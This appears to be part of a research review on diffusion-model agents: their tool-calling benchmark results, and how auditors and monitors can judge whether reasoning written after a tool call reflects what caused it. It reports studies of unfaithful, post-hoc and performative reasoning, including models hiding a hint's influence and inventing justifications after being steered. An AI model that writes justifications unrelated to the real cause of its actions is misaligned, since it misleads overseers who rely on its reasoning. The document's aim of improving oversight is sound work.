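Liu and colleagues published a map of one response, coloured by the order in which the model filled the tokens within each block. The model filled much of the call's framework early, including its opening and closing tags and the structure around the arguments. Parts of the molecule argument stayed masked until late, and the model didn't fill that argument strictly from left to right.

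The molecule is written in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. Benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, is `c1ccccc1`. The two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring, so the last character depends on one near the start. A model that leaves part of the molecule blank can use the text on both sides when it fills the gap. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the model less likely to commit to a wrong tool-call argument.

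Ordering by confidence would tend to produce this pattern anyway, because brackets and field names are easier to predict than the details of a molecule. The map also covers only one response, and nobody has tested whether the order improved the call. Running the same trained SDAR-8B with its blocks filled strictly from left to right would test this. If it still scored 89.0, the advantage would have to come from something other than the order, such as the training.

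The map isn't an example of tool-first decoding either. ChemDiffAgent uses blocks of 64 tokens and writes its reasoning before the call, so it commits any reasoning in earlier blocks before starting the call.

### How much does training on tool calls help?

Zhao and colleagues, in *Metacognitive Decoding*, trained LLaDA-8B on tool-use transcripts. The trained model scored 66.5 per cent on BFCL's live questions and 63.6 on the rest. Without that training, LLaDA-8B scored 11.6 and 23.0 in tests by Lu and colleagues.

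The size of the 55-point gain on live questions depends on the baseline. The gain is 7 points when compared with the 59.6 per cent that Dang and Ermon measured for LLaDA in JSON without training. The samples and prompts differed, so neither figure isolates the effect of training. Zhao and colleagues also trained on one half of BFCL and tested on the other, so their model had already been trained on questions very similar to the test questions.

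Training on a narrower task carries over less well. DLLM-Searcher, which learned to use a single search tool, scored 40.9 per cent on live BFCL questions and 16.1 per cent on the non-live ones. LLaDA-8B-Tools, a publicly released version of LLaDA trained for tool calling, scored 50.0 and 37.3 per cent.

The paper is mainly about a small controller that reduces the computation needed to run a trained diffusion agent. This two-layer network uses the main model's confidence as input and tracks which parts of the turn are complete. When a familiar fragment fits, such as the opening of a search call, the controller can fill it in all at once. It also sets the confidence required for each remaining token and the number of positions the main model processes, adding more if the turn is incomplete.

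The main model stays fixed while the controller learns by trial and error. The controller gets no reward for a wrong answer, and its reward for a correct one is larger when the run used less computation. On LLaDA-8B, the controller cut computation by 24.6 to 43.1 per cent across five test sets. Accuracy rose on four of them and fell by 0.4 points on MuSiQue. On live BFCL questions, it rose from 66.5 to 71.0 per cent.

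### Why did DLLM-Searcher do so much worse?

Zhao and colleagues also tested DLLM-Searcher on three of the question sets from its own paper, using the same measure, which counts a response as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Question set | Score in *DLLM-Searcher* | Score in *Metacognitive Decoding* | LLaDA-8B, trained by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.4 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
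| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 69.8 | 50.4 | 67.1 |
| MuSiQue | 29.0 | 17.8 | 20.7 |

The drop is too large to be due to chance. The original test used 500 questions per set and the new one used 1,000. With samples of that size, random variation would account for a difference of about 5 points on HotpotQA, where the drop was 23.

The search tool is the most likely cause. The agent in *DLLM-Searcher* received the top ten results from live Google searches. Zhao and colleagues don't name the search engine in their test, and a weaker one would lower every model's scores. Other models' scores suggest that the new test was harder in general. LLaDA scored 36.0 per cent on HotpotQA in the original paper without any agent training, while LLaDA-8B-Tools scored only 16.5 per cent in the new one despite training in tool use. The DLLM-Searcher team clearly knew that the search engine could matter, because they ran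 their competitor R1-Searcher with both a local search tool and Google and reported the better result.

The decoding settings may also have differed. DLLM-Searcher's own results came from P-ReAct with blocks of 128, the setup it was trained for. Zhao and colleagues describe P-ReAct but don't say whether they used it in the test. Running the agent in the ordinary order, or in smaller blocks, could have lowered its scores.

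The trained LLaDA-8B beat DLLM-Searcher on all three sets in the new test, but its training had prepared it for that test's tasks. Both groups of scores could be accurate for their own conditions, but the lower ones matter to anyone who wants to use the agent with a search tool other than Google.

DLLM-Searcher also needed six to seven times as much computation per question as the trained LLaDA-8B. In its published settings it commits only one token per pass, while the LLaDA agent commits every token whose confidence is high enough. The difference suggests that committing several tokens per pass could save more time than the 13 to 22 per cent that P-ReAct saved, though computation isn't the same as waiting time.

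### Tool use in current models

The developers of the newest diffusion models have published some tool-use results. Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives scores on Tau2, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. It compares Gemma 4 with DiffusionGemma run in two ways, in its normal diffusion mode and from left to right with the same weights. All three had thinking mode on.

| Tasks | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
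|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Airline | 69.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Telecom | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |
| Average | 56.2 | 60.4 | 68.2 |

DiffusionGemma scores 12 points below Gemma 4 on average. Decoding left to right recovers only about four of those points, so most of the loss comes from the conversion to a diffusion model. But on the AIME mathematics competition, most of the loss comes from parallel decoding. The conversion also included reinforcement learning that made the model's responses much shorter, which may have removed some useful reasoning.

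Turning off DiffusionGemma's thinking mode lowered its score from 71.5 to 57.5 on the retail tasks and from 69.0 to 49.0 on the airline tasks, but raised it slightly on the telecom tasks. The mode adds reasoning before the response, so the drops suggest that sending a customer-service tool call before the model has reasoned could make it less reliable.

Inception lists parallel tool calls and JSON that follows a schema among Mercury 2.5's capabilities but gives no success rate for either. Its announcement says that one customer, the coding company Augment Code, uses Mercury models to compress the history of long sessions and to search for suitable tools, while other models can do the planning and coding. Inception reports that compressing a session now takes about 27 seconds instead of 150 and costs 90 per cent less, with no loss of quality. Lu and colleagues gave diffusion models similar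 supporting jobs in DiffuAgent.

Newer diffusion models are also far better at writing single calls than the models in the January 2026 results. In the DConstrain tests, DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.2 both got more than three quarters of BFCL calls right without constraints.

### Which studies test tool-first order?

The next table sets out the main differences between the studies.

| Study | Training for tool use | Autoregressive comparison | Result for diffusion | Tests tool-first order? |
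|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | None added | Qwen3-8B, Ministral-8B | Far behind | No |
| Zhen and colleagues | Same transcripts for both | A 7B model from the same family | Equal accuracy, faster, more unreadable calls | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Same transcripts for both | Qwen3-8B, the model SDAR-8B came from | About 20 points ahead | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | LLaDA trained on similar tasks | None | Much better than untrained LLaDA | Unclear, for DLLM-Searcher only |
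| *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* | Inherited from Gemma 4, then retrained | Gemma 4 | 12 points behind on Tau2 | No |
| *DLLM-Searcher* | Diffusion model only | R1-Searcher; Qwen3 models prompted to call first | Level with R1-Searcher | Yes |

Differences in training explain the sharpest disagreement between the studies. Diffusion models did worst when they had not been trained on agent tasks and were compared with autoregressive models that were better prepared for them. When both kinds were trained on the same transcripts, the diffusion model matched the autoregressive one in one study and outperformed it in the other. DiffusionGemma is a different case because it is compared with the fully trained model it was converted from, and the conversion partly damaged that model's abilities.

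The task probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. ChemDiffAgent's molecules have dependencies in both directions, and its lead was largest on jobs that needed at least three rounds of calls. The diffusion agent had no overall advantage in web research in Chinese. The two studies also used different base models, and nobody has run the same pair of models on both kinds of task.

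Only *DLLM-Searcher* clearly measured what happens when an agent writes its tool call before its reasoning. It found little change in accuracy, but the test conditions favoured the call-first order. ChemDiffAgent's 20-point lead and the equal scores in *DLLM Agent* come from agents that never had to send a call while their reasoning was still blank, so neither result supports writing the call first.

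## What can an auditor learn from reasoning written after the call?

Suppose an airline's agent refunds the wrong amount, and an auditor reads the reasoning printed above the refund call to find out why. If the agent wrote that reasoning after sending the call, it can't have led to the refund, but the transcript looks the same whichever was written first.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the action, and monitorable if a reader, human or machine, can detect misbehaviour from it. A text can have one property without the other. A reader may miss a subtle mistake even when the reasoning describes it accurately, while an invented justification may still clearly reveal misbehaviour, for example by mentioning instructions the agent found on a web page.

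*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction with two case studies of autoregressive models. In the first, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code, and the researchers suppressed a pattern in its internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns, which is borderline evidence that the stated step contributed to the verdict. Yet a jury of three AI models graded only 42 per cent of the analyses correctly, even with the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 per cent.

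In the second study, a monitor reliably identified the answers that had changed because of a hint from a supposed authority. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the change failed, so nobody knows whether the reasoning was faithful. A rule that used only the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor.

### When the reasoning comes first

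Reasoning written before an action can almost completely determine that action. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing out the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. Qwen3-14B's answers followed the altered arrangement 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Without written steps, no model of up to 14 billion parameters could solve problems with four or more swaps.

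On easier questions, a model may have settled its answer before it starts writing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large autoregressive models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tested three ways of predicting their final answers from unfinished reasoning. The first used a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. The second interrupted the model and forced it to answer. In the third, another language model read the text so far and judged whether it pointed to an answer.

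On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer much better than the reader did at the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

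Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They measure it by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise during a response. A value near zero means that the two rise at about the same rate, as they should if the model is working out its answer in the text.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
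| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have worked out its answers to the hard questions as it wrote. Its visible changes of mind also tended to be genuine, since backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout.

Models can also decide early whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, using only the models' internal activity before the first word of reasoning. The probes scored above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

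The researchers then pushed that activity towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A push in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it argued for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. Someone reading that reasoning could not tell what had caused the call. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary questions, where models pushed towards a wrong answer sometimes invented facts to support it.

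Other decisions do form during the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene. A probe predicting that decision scored 0.664 before the reasoning, barely better than the 0.631 possible from the text alone, and 0.976 after it. With reasoning turned off, the probe scored 0.997 at the same early point, so the model settles the decision much sooner when it has to act immediately. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B, the signal for a needless call is very weak at the end of the prompt and fairly strong by the end of the reasoning, while the signal for omitting a necessary call is already strong before the reasoning.

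An auditor therefore can't assume that reasoning caused a call just because the reasoning came first. But it could have, and it probably did on tasks that need several dependent steps.

### When the call comes first

When the model commits to a call before writing its reasoning, the call can influence the reasoning but not the other way round. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through it, with no direct shortcut from prompt to answer. Tool-first decoding can't meet this definition, because the prompt can affect the current call only through the shortcut. In a test like Xin's, altering the later reasoning would never change the call.

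The reasoning could still be accurate in a looser sense. If *DLLM-Searcher* is right that a diffusion model reasons internally while the text is blank, the model might later write down what it had worked out. But a plausible explanation is easy to write once the action is known. *Recon* (2026), a paper on modelling users, gives the example of someone who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but only the second explains why the person didn't ask for water. Similarly, an agent that has just refunded $240 can write that the customer was entitled to the full fare, even if it only copied the most prominent number in the conversation.

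Reasoning written after a tool call may be worded as if it came before the call. In DLLM-Searcher's Pro Bowl trace, a reader would mistake the late reasoning for a plan.

Unfaithful reasoning can still help an auditor look for misbehaviour, although text written after a decision may reveal less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Young gave 12 reasoning models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. The private reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.8 per cent of cases, but the answer shown to the user mentioned it in only 32.8 per cent. In 11.8 per cent, neither did. The answers came after the reasoning, but the gap can't be attributed to order alone, because the answers were also shorter and written for a different reader, and Young detected mentions by keyword.

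In a tool-first agent, reasoning written after a tool call can still influence the next turn. An auditor should therefore read the reasoning printed above the third call as a possible cause of the fourth. Only the reasoning from earlier turns, the conversation and the previous tool results could have influenced the third call.

### Who can stop the call?

When the reasoning comes first, a person or an automated monitor can read it and block the call. For example, an agent that has to free up space in a company's database might write that a table of bookings "seems to be an old copy" and then ask to delete it. A reviewer who sees "seems" can check the table before approving the deletion. With tool-first decoding, the table is already deleted when this reasoning appears.

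Search queries are rarely worth reviewing in advance, because a bad one usually does little harm. One exception is a query that includes a customer's name and medical condition, because it irreversibly discloses them to the search company.

Developers could let the agent send reversible calls immediately and hold the others, such as payments and deletions, until someone has reviewed the completed reasoning. The agent should still reason before writing a held call. Writing the call first saves no time, and it gives the reviewer worse evidence, because reasoning written with the call already fixed may only justify it.

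Whether a call is reversible can depend on its arguments and on the system around it. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. A company may accept the risk of a mistaken $5 refund but not a $5,000 one. A list of safe tools is therefore only a starting point, and some rules will have to be applied to the completed call before it is sent.

### A log of what was fixed when

An autoregressive model writes text in the order it appears on the page, but an auditor of a diffusion model needs a separate record of the writing order. The decoder can easily supply one because it already selects which positions to fill in each pass. A log like the one Yeom and colleagues kept for answers could show when the decoder committed each part of a tool call.

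In the refund example, the correct amount was $204 after a 15 per cent fee. Part of a log for it might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Pass | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The decoder writes the tags around the call | Not applicable |
| 14 | The model commits the booking reference | 0.95 |
| 22 | The model commits the amount, 240 | 0.38 (next choice: 204, at 0.21) |
| 30 | The call is complete, and the program sends it | Not applicable |
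| 74 | The model commits "15 per cent fee" in the reasoning | 0.97 |

On the finished page, the fee appears above the refund, as if the agent had taken it into account. The log shows that the fee was not yet on the canvas when the model fixed the amount, and that 204 was its second choice. It also shows that the program sent a payment the model had little confidence in, a fault the developers can fix.

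To be useful in an investigation, a log would need at least

- each token and the pass in which it committed, with its original probability (before any bias or format constraint) and the main alternatives
- whether the model chose the token or the software inserted it, as with tags and pre-filled field names
- any later change to a committed token
- a copy of the canvas at the moment the program sent the call, and the times of the call and its result
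- the model version, decoder settings and random seed, so that someone can repeat the run.

In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) built a simpler log for DiffusionGemma. Without altering the model, they attached a recorder to its sampler to log the positions accepted in each round and their entropy. Their results show several ways to misread such a log.

In JSON output, 72 per cent of token pairs were accepted in the same round, so an auditor can't tell from the log which of the two came first. Across 600 runs, the sampler also reopened accepted positions 4,524 times, and only 220 runs had no such reversals. A log that kept only the first acceptance would sometimes assign a token to a round in which its position held a different one. The model also accepts the end tokens that pad unused positions early, which made its order look almost completely right-to-left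 until Asaria and colleagues excluded those positions. The order was then moderately left-to-right for prose, code and mathematics, with almost no direction for JSON.

Low confidence is a useful warning sign on only some tasks. On GSM8K, all the answers in the most confident third were correct, compared with 62 per cent in the least confident third. On factual recall questions, confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

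A log of P-ReAct would be much easier to read, because the decoder commits one token per pass and never changes it. But no log of tokens can show what the network computed. Yeom and colleagues stress that an answer committed after a few steps isn't necessarily a guess, since the network has processed the whole question in every pass. The log in the refund example proves that the written fee didn't influence the amount, but not that the fee rule in the conversation had no influence. Evidence about that would have to come from the network's internal activity. *D²-Monitor* (2026) uses such activity, recorded across the decoding steps, to monitor diffusion models for safety.

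### Reading the model's guesses

An auditor could also save the model's predictions for the unfinished positions in each pass and read them as a series of drafts. If the model commits one token per pass in a block of 128, that makes 128 + 127 + … + 1 = 8,256 predictions per turn. Saving only tokens with a probability above 3 per cent would leave at most 33 candidates per prediction, and usually far fewer.

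Few studies have directly examined how well a diffusion model's intermediate drafts reveal its reasoning. The most thorough is *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, by a team at Google DeepMind. After each round, DiffusionGemma passes its canvas to the next round, along with a vector for each position that blends the tokens it is considering. The team estimated the longest chain of computation the model can carry out without producing anything readable. If the canvas and vectors are unreadable, this chain is 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, assuming the maximum of 48 rounds. If they are readable, it is only 1.1 times as long.

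To find out which figure applies, the researchers kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 per cent in each vector. This didn't lower the model's benchmark scores, so the model doesn't appear to need anything hidden in the less likely tokens. They then compared the remaining tokens with the finished text in 800 conversations. Even in the first rounds, over 85 per cent matched or resembled a final token at the same position or a nearby one. The drafts are therefore mostly readable, although the researchers admit that a readable token could still mislead.

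The drafts sometimes contain a step that the final text leaves out. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3, used it to calculate the later terms and only then replaced it with "Gold". An auditor who saw only the finished text would miss the 3 that the later numbers depended on.

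The team also ran existing monitorability tests, in which a monitor reads a model's output and tries to infer facts about its behaviour, such as whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer. DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, even though it wrote less reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder. But the responses ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order from left to right. A tool-first agent puts the call and its reasoning in the same canvas, and the team didn't test monitorability within a single canvas. They also didn't establish how often the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. No published study seems to have measured whether a diffusion agent's reasoning is faithful to its tool calls.

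For P-ReAct, the most useful draft would be the one from just before the program sent the call. Filling every blank reasoning position with the model's top guess would give a rough version of the reasoning at that point. If that version mentioned a 15 per cent fee, the model had at least represented the fee before the program sent the refund. But the guesses might not form proper sentences, and they wouldn't prove that the model had used them to write the call.

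### Masking the call again

An auditor could also check the call against the finished reasoning by masking the call and having the model fill it in again with the reasoning visible. Nobody appears to have tested this on tool calls, but remasking is a familiar way to improve answers. For example, in *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to decide which of LLaDA's tokens to mask again so that the model can correct them in light of newer text.

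If a different call comes back, the finished reasoning doesn't support the original one, and someone should look into it. If the same call comes back, the auditor learns much less, because the model wrote the reasoning to go with that call. The Springfield example shows how misleading agreement can be. The queries for Massachusetts and Illinois were equally likely at first, and the reasoning matched the query nine times in ten. If the agent writes its query first, then the reasoning, and then draws the query again, it gets the same query with probability

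0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The check would approve 82 per cent of the queries, although each one began as a coin toss.

The closest experiment is in *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026), where diffusion models received new evidence partway through answering a question. The researchers either left the canvas alone, masked only the answer, or masked everything the model had written. With correct evidence, Dream got 13 of 100 answers right when it kept its canvas, 65 when it rewrote the answer, and 66 when it rewrote everything. LLaDA got only 8 right when it rewrote just the answer, but did much better when it rewrote everything. The text it had already written apparently kept it from changing its answer, so masking only the call might reveal very little about a LLaDA agent.

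Rewriting an answer sometimes made it worse. When the evidence was false, it raised the number of times Dream gave the false answer from 7 to 44. A tool call filled in again after faulty reasoning could go wrong in the same way, so an agent shouldn't automatically replace the original call with the new one.

A stronger check would mask the reasoning as well, restore the context from before the call, and run the turn again with the reasoning first. In the Springfield example, the new query would differ from the original half the time, so a few repeats would show that the original query was a guess. Each repeat takes a full turn of computation, but a company could run the check overnight on a sample of past calls without slowing the agent down. The results would show which kinds of call the agent can safely write before the reasoning.
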